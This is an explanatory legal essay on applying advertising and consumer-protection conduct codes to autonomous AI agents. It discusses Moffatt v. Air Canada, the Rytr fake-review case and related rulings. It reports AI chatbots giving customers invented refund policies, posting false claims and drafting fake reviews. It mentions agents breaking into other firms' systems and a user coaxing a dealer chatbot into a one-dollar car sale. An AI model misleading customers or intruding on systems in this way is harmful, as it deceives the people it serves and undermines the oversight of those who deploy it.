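# Effect-based conduct codes when the speaker is an autonomous AI agent

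## What effect-based conduct codes require and whom they hold responsible

An effect-based conduct code judges a message by its likely effect on the people who receive it. An advertisement that would lead a sensible reader to believe something false breaks the code, whether a copywriter or a computer wrote it. Such codes govern most commercial persuasion in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, including advertising, consumer sales, investment marketing and the way lawyers describe their services.

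The drafters of effect-based conduct codes had human speakers in mind. Software can now write persuasive messages and send them before anyone has read them. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says businesses may already be using such software for tasks such as answering customers' queries, recommending products and managing marketing campaigns.

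### Four families of code

The advertising codes are voluntary rules that the industry writes and pays bodies to enforce. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a worldwide business organization, issued its first in 1937. The eleventh edition (ICC, 2024) forbids any claim likely to mislead the consumer, whether through words, pictures, omission or exaggeration. National codes follow the same principles. The UK's main advertising code, which the Advertising Standards Authority enforces, forbids marketing that materially misleads or is likely to do so.

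Consumer protection law binds every seller. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices. All fifty states have similar statutes, which also let consumers sue (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, *Algorithmic UDAP*, 2025). UK law forbids practices that mislead consumers into decisions they would not otherwise have made. The UK rules originally implemented the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (Competition and Markets Authority technical note). Parliament replaced them with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 but kept most of their substance.

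The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry runs under government oversight, regulates US brokerage firms. In *Communications with the Public*, a chapter of its oversight report, FINRA explains that its rules are based on the principle that what a firm tells the public must be fair and balanced and must not mislead investors. An accurate message can still be unbalanced if it describes an investment's gains but leaves out the risk of loss.

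The core rule for lawyers is the American Bar Association's Model Rule 7.1, the template for most state rules. It bars lawyers from making false or misleading statements about themselves or their services. Even a true statement can violate the rule if a reasonable person would probably draw a conclusion from it that the facts do not support.

### The US deception test

The FTC's test is the most fully developed of these standards. The *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), a letter to Congress, condensed decades of earlier cases into three conditions.

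1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. Silence can be enough. A dealer who sells a late-model used car at close to list price, and keeps quiet about an earlier use that buyers would dislike, may have deceived them without a false word.
2. The message would mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC illustrated the limit in 1963 with Danish pastry: a few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark, but an American baker may still use the name. The majority does not have to fall for a claim, though. A message that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive, and a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings answers for the false one.
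3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety.

The FTC does not have to prove intent to show deception. A seller who sincerely believes a false claim has still deceived people, whereas some fraud rules require scienter (an intent to deceive or, in most US courts, recklessness). Evidence of intent does help the FTC. If the seller meant to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that consumers were reasonable to take it that way, and if the seller knew that the claim was false, the FTC presumes that the claim mattered to buyers.

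The FTC asks whether a message is likely to mislead, and it can often answer by reading the message. It does not have to find a victim. As the US advertisers' association, ANA (2025), puts it, the Commission "need not prove actual injury to consumers".

Advertisers must also have evidence for a claim before they make it, a requirement called substantiation. The FTC reasons that anyone who states a fact about a product implies that they have grounds for it. If they have none, the advertisement gives consumers a false impression and is deceptive for that reason alone.

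A separate test applies to unfair practices. According to Gillis and colleagues, the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

### The average consumer

UK and EU law also tests conduct against an imagined person, the average consumer. *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), the CMA's guide to the 2024 Act, defines this person as "reasonably well informed, reasonably observant and reasonably circumspect". A misleading practice is unlawful if it is likely to cause this person to take a "transactional decision" that they would not have taken otherwise. The term covers much more than buying, including clicking through to a website and choosing whether to ask for a refund.

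The average consumer is an imagined person, not a statistical average, and enforcers need no evidence that any real consumer was affected. When a trader targets a particular group, the court pictures an average member of that group. It does the same when the trader could reasonably have foreseen that a group was especially vulnerable through age, ill health, credulity or circumstances. For example, an advertisement for training courses aimed at people who have just lost their jobs has to be fair to someone in that position. The FTC also adjusts for the audience. It would consider how a claimed cure marketed to the terminally ill looks to an ordinary terminally ill patient, and how a drug advertisement aimed at doctors looks to a doctor.

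UK law is only partly effect-based. Parliament also banned 32 practices regardless of their effect on the average consumer, including fake reviews and false claims that a product treats disease.

### Why the codes disregard the medium

All these standards are deliberately technology-neutral, so they apply in the same way whatever tool or medium produced or carried the message. The ICC applies its code to all marketing "regardless of form, format or medium of delivery", and in *Responsible AI in marketing* (2026) it says the code applies whatever technology advertisers use. FINRA also designed its content standards to accommodate evolving technology.

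One reason is that a list of forbidden techniques would invite sellers to find one that was not on it. A US appeals court made a similar point in a 1982 case about painkiller advertising. If the FTC could not consider an advertisement's overall impression, the judges wrote, it would have little recourse against "crafty advertisers" who deceived people by means other than spoken words. The other reason is speed. The ICC argues that self-regulation lets business respond to new practices more quickly than legislation can, and that a good code reduces the need for detailed statutes.

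The approach has worked well with earlier media. The cases behind the 1983 statement involved mouthwash labels, television commercials and encyclopedia salespeople who lied about why they had called, and the FTC could apply one test to them all. The FTC (2016) restated that test, unchanged, in its policy on online advertisements that imitate news and other editorial content. FINRA now uses its existing rules to fault push notifications from trading apps and posts that influencers write on a broker's behalf.

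The encyclopedia cases most closely resemble a conversation with an AI agent. A doorstep pitch is private and spoken, and it varies from house to house. The rules have always covered such one-to-one persuasion, and the FTC could enforce them partly because it accepts consumers' testimony about what a salesperson told them.

New media led the drafters to add provisions, and much of what they added concerns who is responsible for a message. When customers' comments began to appear beside advertisements, the ICC decided that the person who posted a comment is responsible for it until the marketer reuses it, when responsibility passes to the marketer. The ICC also added provisions for influencers, and its definition of an influencer already includes machine-made avatars.

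A more basic objection is that rules about truth miss much of what makes persuasion work. *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age*, on Schneier on Security, warns about psychological pressure, which regulators have found far harder to control than false claims. Its example is a cosmetics company that shows someone advertisements designed to lower their self-esteem and then advertises its products. Everything in those advertisements could be true. The objection is stronger against the US deception test than against UK law, which separately bans aggressive practices, including those that use undue influence.

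### The two halves of a code

Each of these codes has a content standard and a set of responsibility rules. The content standard requires a message to be, for example, truthful or fair and balanced. The responsibility rules determine who answers for the message, who must approve it, what records to keep and whom a regulator can punish. The content standard depends little on the medium, but the responsibility rules rest on four assumptions about how persuasion happens.

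Under these codes, the speaker is known. The ICC holds the "marketer" responsible, including for outsourced work. UK law applies to the "trader", which includes people acting on the trader's behalf but would usually exclude a private individual who occasionally sells unwanted items online. FINRA regulates its member firms, and state authorities discipline individual lawyers.

The messages can be counted. Brokerage firms must submit some kinds of message to FINRA's reviewers, and new firms must submit all their widely distributed retail communications during their first year. FINRA also criticizes firms that check too small a sample of their electronic messages, and sampling makes sense only if the sample resembles the rest.

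Everyone who sees an advertisement sees the same text. When an advertising body upholds a complaint, the marketer may have to change or withdraw the advertisement, and the body publishes its decision. Other advertisers can then look at the same advertisement and learn from it.

Last, these codes assume that someone chose the words. The substantiation requirement depends on this, since nobody can gather evidence for a claim they do not know they are about to make. So does the FTC's presumption that express claims are material. To support that presumption, the FTC quotes the Supreme Court's reasoning that a business's willingness to promote its products shows that it believes consumers are interested. That inference is fair for a slogan that a marketing department picked, but much weaker for a sentence that a language model generated halfway through a chat.

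### What counts as an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps toward a goal, including writing and sending messages, without a person approving each one. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, proposed a five-level scale of autonomy in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). The law firm Ashurst lists the levels as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor.

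The important distinction for a conduct code is whether a person reads the message before it goes out. A copywriter who asks a chatbot for twenty slogans, picks one and edits it is using a drafting tool. The copywriter is the responsible author, meaning an identifiable person who chose or approved the words and can be made to justify or withdraw them. A shop owner might instead instruct a system to win back customers who have not ordered for a year. The system searches the order history, selects whom to contact, writes a different message to each customer, sends them all and answers the replies. The owner may never read any of the messages. An employee who approves five hundred drafts with one click falls between these two cases. A person formally reviewed the drafts, but probably nobody could have judged each one.

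The parties involved with an agent can include the developer, who built the model or tool; the deployer, the business that uses it to deal with customers; and the operator, who started this particular agent and gave it its instructions. In the shop example, the owner is both deployer and operator, but an operator can also be a private individual with no business.

Official advice so far suits AI tools that draft text better than agents that hold conversations. In its guide, the ICC asks companies how they will verify claims that AI generates, which is easiest when there is a pause between writing and publication. The guide does not cover AI in customer service. The CMA does address agents, and tells businesses to have someone with suitable experience regularly review AI-generated campaigns, especially statements to customers. But when an agent is in live conversation, a regular reviewer mostly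 reads what customers have already received.

### An agent recommends a supplement

Suppose an online shop's AI agent, chatting with a customer who sleeps badly, writes that a herbal supplement "cures" insomnia. The shop has no evidence for this. Nobody at the shop wrote or read the sentence, and no other customer has seen it.

The content standard is easy to apply here. Under the FTC's test, the sentence is an express claim with no reasonable basis, and a person who wants to sleep could reasonably believe it. The FTC presumes the claim is material because it is express and, separately, because it concerns health. The shop could call it sales talk, but the FTC excuses only boasts that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and it once rejected that defence from a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle". A small disclaimer under the chat window would probably not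 help. A correction three messages later might not help either, because a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

UK law lists 32 banned practices, one of which is falsely claiming that a product treats disease or corrects a physiological function. The CMA gives the example of a seller who claims without proof that a bed prevents backache. Sending the message to only one customer is no defence, because a single act counts as a commercial practice.

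The responsibility rules leave more to settle:

- Whose statement is it: the shop's, the developer's, or that of some other firm that configured the agent?
- Who should have approved the sentence, and at what point could they have done so?
- Who should have held the evidence for a claim that nobody planned to make?
- How many other customers received something similar, and would the shop's records reveal it?
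- What is there to withdraw, when the next customer will get different words?
- Where a rule does require a guilty state of mind, whose mind should a court examine?

The CMA has answered the first question for UK businesses. The shop is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent, and it can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law. The fourth question will probably decide whether a regulator acts. A regulator is unlikely to open a case over one sentence in one chat, so it needs to know whether the agent has been making the claim repeatedly.

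### Four strains

These questions come from four separate strains on the codes. The first is attribution, the legal step of treating an agent's words as those of a person or firm, which becomes harder as more parties or agents contribute to the message. The second is volume, which strains approval, sampling and record-keeping when an agent sends more messages than people can read. The third is personalization. Each recipient may get a different text, so there is no shared advertisement for a regulator to examine or a competitor to challenge. The fourth is the absence of a responsible author, meaning an identifiable person or firm that chose the words and could be made to justify or withdraw them.

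According to the law firm Wiggin, the UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) warned that greater autonomy and opaque interactions between agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility". On 30 October 2026, in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, they set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which work for individuals.

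## When a company's chatbot misinforms a customer: the Air Canada case

Responsibility for an agent's words is easiest to assign when a business uses the agent to answer customers on its own website. The business chose the tool and put its own name on the page, and customers believe they are dealing with the company. Yet in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said.

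### What the chatbot told Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because a close relative has died, and Moffatt asked the site's support chatbot about them. According to its answer, passengers who needed to leave immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate on a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

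The chatbot's answer was wrong because Air Canada does not accept bereavement requests after the trip. The airline's bereavement travel page made this clear, and the chatbot's answer linked to it. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply. Moffatt paid full price for both flights, $794.98 out and $845.38 back, and asked for the refund on 17 November.

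Air Canada refused, and Moffatt argued with it by email over the winter. In February 2023, after receiving a screenshot of the chat, a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay. Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal without a lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

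### Negligent misrepresentation, element by element

Moffatt's complaint did not say what kind of legal claim it was. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which applies when a seller carelessly gives a customer false information and the customer loses money as a result. Moffatt had to show that five things were each more likely true than not.

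1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was selling a service to a consumer. A company in that position must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own web page.
3. Air Canada was negligent. The airline replied that the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that it had not explained why the page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.
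4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers accepted this too, since Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, and had pursued the refund in just the way the chatbot described.

The standard in the first element, accurate and not misleading, is close to the content standard in the advertising and consumer codes. But a regulator such as the FTC can act on a message that is likely to mislead, whereas Moffatt had to prove actual reliance, actual loss and carelessness on the airline's part.

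There was little evidence of carelessness. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers had no test results or monitoring records to weigh. A company that showed it checked its chatbot against its fare rules every week would have a much better argument on the third element, but *Moffatt* gives little guidance on whether that argument would succeed.

### Why the "separate legal entity" argument failed

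Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

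The famous phrase is therefore Rivers's reading of the argument, not a quotation from the airline. Taken literally, Air Canada's position would also have excused it from liability for what its human staff said, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary employment law.

The version about software has a different flaw, which is that an AI system is not a legal person. The Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most countries only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe duties, be a defendant or pay damages. If Rivers had held the chatbot responsible for its own statements, Moffatt would have had a good claim against software that could not appear in court or pay him.

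Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms that govern its tickets. This may have been its better argument, but the airline described the terms without filing them, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. The decision leaves open whether a well-drafted term could have protected the airline.

Rivers measured the loss as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. She awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. Air Canada wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered, but it had no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it. The tribunal made two $10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour. The two tickets cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare comes to $464.23, not $474.23. By the tribunal's own method, damages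 should have been $670.88.

The decision is a limited precedent for AI. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings do not bind other courts, and the chat took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, presents the case as one of AI hallucination, but the chatbot may have been an older kind that retrieves prewritten answers. If so, someone at Air Canada or its supplier chose the words. Rivers's rule covers both scripted and generative chatbots, though the comparison with a fixed web page suits scripted ones better.

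### Disclaimers and later rulings

A company that loses the "separate entity" argument may instead argue that it warned users not to trust the chatbot. This worked for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the output falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organization. Walters sued for defamation. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could produce false information, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist did not believe it. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered a loss.

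In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg, Germany, issued a preliminary order against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, after Grok falsely posted that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. The court treated Grok's post as xAI's own statement.

Neither case involved a seller describing its own terms to a buyer, which probably matters more than the wording of any disclaimer. ChatGPT's user was asking a general-purpose tool about a stranger's lawsuit and had other ways to check the answer. Moffatt was asking Air Canada about its own refunds. Few people would expect to need a second source for that, and an airline installs a chatbot partly so that customers do not have to read the fare rules.

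In a negligence claim, a prominent warning would still give the company an argument that the customer's reliance was unreasonable. It would help less under consumer protection law. The CMA (2026) requires businesses to give consumers information that is clear and not misleading, and to have fair terms and conditions. A general notice that answers may be wrong does not make a particular wrong answer clear.

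### Three routes from the agent's words to the company

Lawyers have three main ways of treating an agent's words as the company's, and they do not always lead to the same result.

Rivers used direct liability, which treats the chat as something the company published, like a price list, so there is no need to decide what kind of thing the chatbot is. This approach works best when the agent is on the company's own website. It should also cover an agent that sends emails from the company's address, since the company supplies the channel and the name there too. Under the FTC's deception test, which doesn't require intent, direct liability makes the company responsible for a false statement even if the company took care. In a claim like Moffatt's, the customer must still prove negligence.

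Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong itself. The doctrine requires a wrongdoer for whom the employer is responsible, and strictly speaking software cannot be one because it owes no duties. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* argues that the approach fails where there is no obvious human agent, since the candidates might include the company that created the AI, the programmer and the person who prompted it. There are fewer candidates for a chatbot on an airline's website than the law firm suggests, but there is still no employee whose wrong the airline could be responsible for.

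An employer can also escape vicarious liability when an employee does something unconnected with the job, which English judges have called going on a "frolic". A company could try to describe a bizarre chatbot answer that way. That argument isn't available if the company is directly liable for what its website says, because a website has no activities separate from the company's business.

Apparent authority concerns promises more than wrongs. If a company's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may act for it, the company is bound by what that person agrees to, even if it had privately forbidden the agreement. This doctrine fits software better than vicarious liability does, because it depends on the company's conduct and the customer's belief, and hardly at all on the agent's state of mind. A customer who sees a chat window labelled "customer support" has good reason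 to think the chatbot can explain the refund policy.

Apparent authority and negligent misrepresentation can lead to different remedies. Suppose a hotel's chatbot offers a $190 room for $90. A guest who relies on apparent authority would ask the hotel to honour the $90 price, while one who relies on negligent misrepresentation would ask for whatever the false statement cost them, which may be nothing if they found out before paying. Moffatt's damages came close to the promised refund, so the tribunal did not have to choose between the two remedies.

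Requiring the customer's belief to be reasonable also protects the company. In December 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website got the chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. The dealer did not sell the car, and a court would be very unlikely to force the sale, because nobody could reasonably believe that the dealer had authorized that price.

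It is less clear whether an AI agent is an "agent" in law, and Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* treats this as a key open question. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that, under the standard American definition, agency arises when a principal and an agent both consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under its control. Software does not consent, so the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

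Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has examined these doctrines more systematically in a discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*. The paper considers how existing private law applies to chains of AI suppliers and users, and does not propose legislation. The consultancy Access Partnership reads it as an audit of where the law works, where it is under strain and where it may fail.

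### The regulators' position

Regulators have mostly avoided the doctrinal question and focused on the result. In its March 2026 guidance, the CMA compared AI agents to employees to describe how much responsibility the business carries, but it did not commit to the view that vicarious liability applies to software.

The CMA revised the guidance in October 2026, and on 24 November it repeated in a statement on personal AI agents that these products are subject to the same rules as any other. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the guidance is not legally binding and treats it as a guide to what the CMA expects. The consumer legislation behind it is binding, and a business that breaks it may have to compensate customers as well as pay a fine.

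New Zealand's Commerce Commission reached the same position on 18 November 2026. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), the guidance creates no new law and explains how the Fair Trading Act 1986 applies to chatbots, AI-written product descriptions and other tools, including those bought from outside the business. The Commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said that using AI "does not shift that accountability and responsibility". A business needs reasonable grounds for any claim it makes, and the Commission warns that AI output alone is not necessarily evidence that a claim is true. A business therefore cannot defend a chatbot's claim by citing the chatbot's confidence in it.

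Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US FTC, discussed AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, he criticized companies for describing agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability. Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

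Ferguson was speaking after incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The comparison fits a chatbot that invents a refund policy less well, because nobody told the chatbot to do that. It still suggests that the company is responsible, but here the reason is that the company chose the tool and put it in front of customers.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. That is a sensible forecast of what FTC investigators will ask for, but a conference remark does not oblige anyone to keep logs.

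California has gone further with a statute, AB 316, which since 1 January 2026 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else shares the fault.

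A company may revive the autonomy argument as one about foreseeability, claiming that nobody could have predicted this particular answer, but it did not need to predict the exact words. Everyone who installs a language model knows, or ought to know, that it sometimes makes things up, and a false statement about refunds is an obvious example in a customer-service chat.

### Is the agent like an employee?

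The CMA's comparison gives customers the right result. It is less convincing as a description of how a business controls its agent.

Employers rely partly on employees having something to lose. Riedl and Desai note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, which software cannot. They give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the overspending exceeded the agent's authority, a human agent would owe the $50 difference. When the agent is software, the business bears the $50 unless a supplier agrees to cover it. The company is therefore still responsible for the mistake, but it can't turn to the person who made it.

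Companies can correct an AI agent instead of disciplining it. The CMA advises them to refine prompts or workflows quickly when an agent misbehaves, and one change can correct every later conversation, unlike a warning letter to an employee. The correction is reliable with a scripted chatbot but less so with a language model, because a new instruction lowers the chance of the error but may not remove it. A small shop that bought its chatbot may be unable to do much of what the CMA calls training, beyond supplying the right documents and instructions and testing the answers.

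A new employee who does not know the refund policy may say so and ask a colleague. An AI system may instead invent an answer that sounds like real policy, which PYMNTS calls confabulation. The customer gets no sign that anything is wrong.

The larger difference is that a chatbot can repeat the same error to everyone who asks, while a misinformed clerk misleads only the customers who reach that clerk. Individual lawsuits put little pressure on a company to fix such an error. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers an answer that costs each of them $650, roughly Moffatt's loss, for a total of $650,000. If one in a hundred pursues the claim to the end, as Moffatt did for more than a year, the company pays ten awards of about $800, or $8,000, which may be less than the cost of fixing the chatbot.

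Regulators can change that sum. The CMA's power to fine a company does not depend on how many customers complain. New Zealand's Fair Trading Act sets a maximum penalty of NZ$600,000 for a business, but News Wire reports that each separate breach may bring its own penalty. In August 2026 a New Zealand court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay NZ$1,104,000 for conduct that included undisclosed reviews by its own staff. The case did not involve AI, but it gives an idea of how penalties can add up.

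It is unclear when a repeated error becomes a breach. The CMA writes that a business that fails to fix problems quickly "may end up breaking the law", which suggests that the delay is the offence. But it also holds businesses responsible whenever an agent does something illegal, and under UK law a single misleading answer to a customer can break the law. These statements are consistent if the first wrong answer is already a breach and prompt correction mainly affects whether the CMA takes action. A business should probably plan on that basis.

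### What a human in the loop can catch

The CMA's main safeguard is "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions. Its examples describe a regular review, which is looser than what the phrase usually suggests, a person approving each action before it takes effect. For customer queries, the reviewer should look at the agent's responses, along with complaints and feedback. For refunds, the reviewer should check whether the agent's decisions reflect each customer's request and the applicable time limits. Such a review would have protected Moffatt only if it had caught the error before 11 November.

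A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on how common the error is. If 1% of all chats contain a mistake, a reviewer who reads 100 chosen at random has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and one who reads 300 has about a 95% chance. But bereavement refunds are a rare subject. If one chat in 1,000 concerns them and the chatbot gets half of those wrong, the reviewer would need to read about 6,000 random chats for a 95% chance of seeing one of these mistakes. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find an error that is rare overall but nearly certain to hurt the few people it affects.

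Testing the agent directly would be better. A member of staff could take each rule on the fare page, ask the chatbot about it in several ways and compare the answers. The New Zealand Commission recommends regular tests of customer-facing tools, and the CMA wants tests before launch as well. One method the CMA mentions is the A/B test, which compares two versions to see which performs better with real users. If the company measures performance by sales, the test may favour the version that misleads people into buying.

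A company can still leave some decisions to a person. Ashurst's *Free agent?*, a law firm's summary of the CMA's guidance and the policy paper published with it, lists the safeguards in the CMA's worked example of an agent that shops and switches providers for a consumer. They include mandatory confirmation from the user before high-risk actions and audit logs that show rapid intervention when errors occur. A company could adapt the idea by having its chatbot pass any question about a refund exception to an employee. This would slow some replies and reduce the savings from using a chatbot, but an employee would handle the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage.

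Logs matter for customers too. The best evidence in *Moffatt* was a screenshot the customer happened to keep. Without it, the tribunal might have had to weigh Moffatt's memory against the airline's web page, which stated the correct policy.

### Who bears the loss, the deployer or the vendor

Customers can claim from the deployer. The deployer's contract with the vendor that sold it the system mostly determines whether it can then recover the money. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* predicts that contracts will still be the main way to divide responsibility along AI supply chains, and that disputes will shift to negligence law where a contract offers no protection.

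Those contracts tend to favour the vendor. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers typically provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and reliability. A business that buys an agent therefore usually bears the risk of what it does, unless the business has negotiated hard. Many contracts also state that customers should not rely on the output, and with agents the disclaimer extends to actions. A vendor may therefore sell a business a system for answering customers while disclaiming any assurance that its answers are right, and the business cannot easily pass the same disclaimer on to its customers.

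An airline may be able to negotiate better terms than a corner shop that subscribes to a chatbot online, which will probably have to accept the standard ones. The shop is also less likely to have anyone who can test the system, so the loss can fall on the party that understands the technology least.

The European think tank interface argues that when agents become autonomous enough to leave users little control, responsibility should shift to the developers and other upstream companies best placed to prevent harm. It compares this to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, under which liability moves from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy.

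The comparison with a self-driving car suits a passive user better than a business. A passenger did not configure the car and does not sell its services, whereas an airline decides what its chatbot is for, gives it the fare rules and saves money on staff. The vendor may know nothing about bereavement refunds. Fault also depends on the cause of the error. An out-of-date policy document is the airline's fault, but an error the model makes despite having a correct document looks more like the vendor's. The deployer should probably remain answerable to customers, who should not have to investigate the supply chain over $650, and be able to recover from the vendor when the vendor is at fault. Standard "as is" terms often block such recovery. The FTC's case against Rytr raised the separate question of whether regulators can pursue a tool's supplier directly.

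### How far attribution is settled

It is close to settled that a business must answer to its own customers for what its agent tells them through its own channels. According to a summary of the DRCF paper on agentic AI, no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. The New Zealand Commission agrees, and California has barred the equivalent defence by statute. A company's remaining arguments are that the customer relied unreasonably on what the agent wrote and, in negligence, that the company took enough care.

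Attribution is harder when agents from several companies are involved. UK Finance (2025), the British banking industry's trade body, calls liability "a key area of uncertainty" where several agents interact, because a flaw in one can spread through the others and make the source hard to find. If an airline's agent asks a hotel's agent about cancellation terms and passes a wrong answer to a traveller, the airline is responsible under Rivers's reasoning for what appeared on its website. But the airline could reply that it was only relaying the hotel's terms, and the traveller may be unable to tell which agent introduced the mistake.

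## When the supplier of the AI tool is blamed: the FTC's Rytr case

Moffatt knew which company's chatbot had given the wrong answer, but someone reading a fake review of a roofer cannot tell whether a customer, the roofer or a computer wrote it. Tracing thousands of these reviews to the businesses behind them is slow, so the company that supplied the writing software can look like an easier target. In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against one such supplier, a writing service called Rytr. Fifteen months later it set aside its order against Rytr and declared that the company had broken no law.

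### What the tool produced

Rytr sells an online "writing assistant" that drafts text for 43 purposes, including emails, blog posts and story plots. In April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". The subscriber chose a tone, such as "convincing" or "worried", typed a few keywords and received up to three drafts to copy. A $29 monthly subscription removed the limit on output.

The FTC's *Complaint* quoted drafts that Rytr had produced from short prompts. When one user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. When another entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", it wrote a recommendation in the voice of a roofer who had used the company for over two years. Neither user had mentioned shedding or a career in roofing. The FTC argued that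 such drafts would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them.

The FTC also had Rytr's usage records. By the FTC's count, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 had each generated more than 1,000, and 630 had each generated more than 100. Together they generated at least 380,000 reviews, even if the larger groups include the heavier users. One subscriber generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, an average of one every 68 seconds throughout the month. Someone who had signed up with a business email address generated thousands for a business of the same name.

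These figures are numbers of drafts. The FTC did not identify any that a subscriber had published, and its critics based much of their case on that lack of evidence.

### Two theories against a supplier

Rytr itself had made no claims to consumers about any roofer or shampoo, so the FTC could not simply apply its deception test to Rytr's own words and relied on two other theories.

Under "means and instrumentalities" liability, a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The FTC alleged that Rytr's review tool was such a means. It also alleged that offering the tool was an unfair practice, because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews that readers could not detect and that would take sales from honest competitors. The FTC saw no offsetting benefit because it thought the tool had little or no legitimate use.

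Rytr settled, and the FTC's final order, issued in December 2024 on a 3–2 vote, barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or promoted for that purpose. Rytr also accepted twenty years of compliance reporting, according to *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. It had already withdrawn the review feature and could keep selling its other drafting tools.

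### The dissents

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two opponents, had each written a dissent when the FTC published the complaint. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, challenged the means-and-instrumentalities claim by tracing the idea to its origin. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled against Winsted Hosiery, a manufacturer that had falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops knew the truth, but the court held it responsible for giving the shops the means to defraud their customers. The FTC later applied the idea to firms that made punch boards for illegal lotteries, and to organizers of pyramid schemes who wrote false sales pitches for recruits to repeat.

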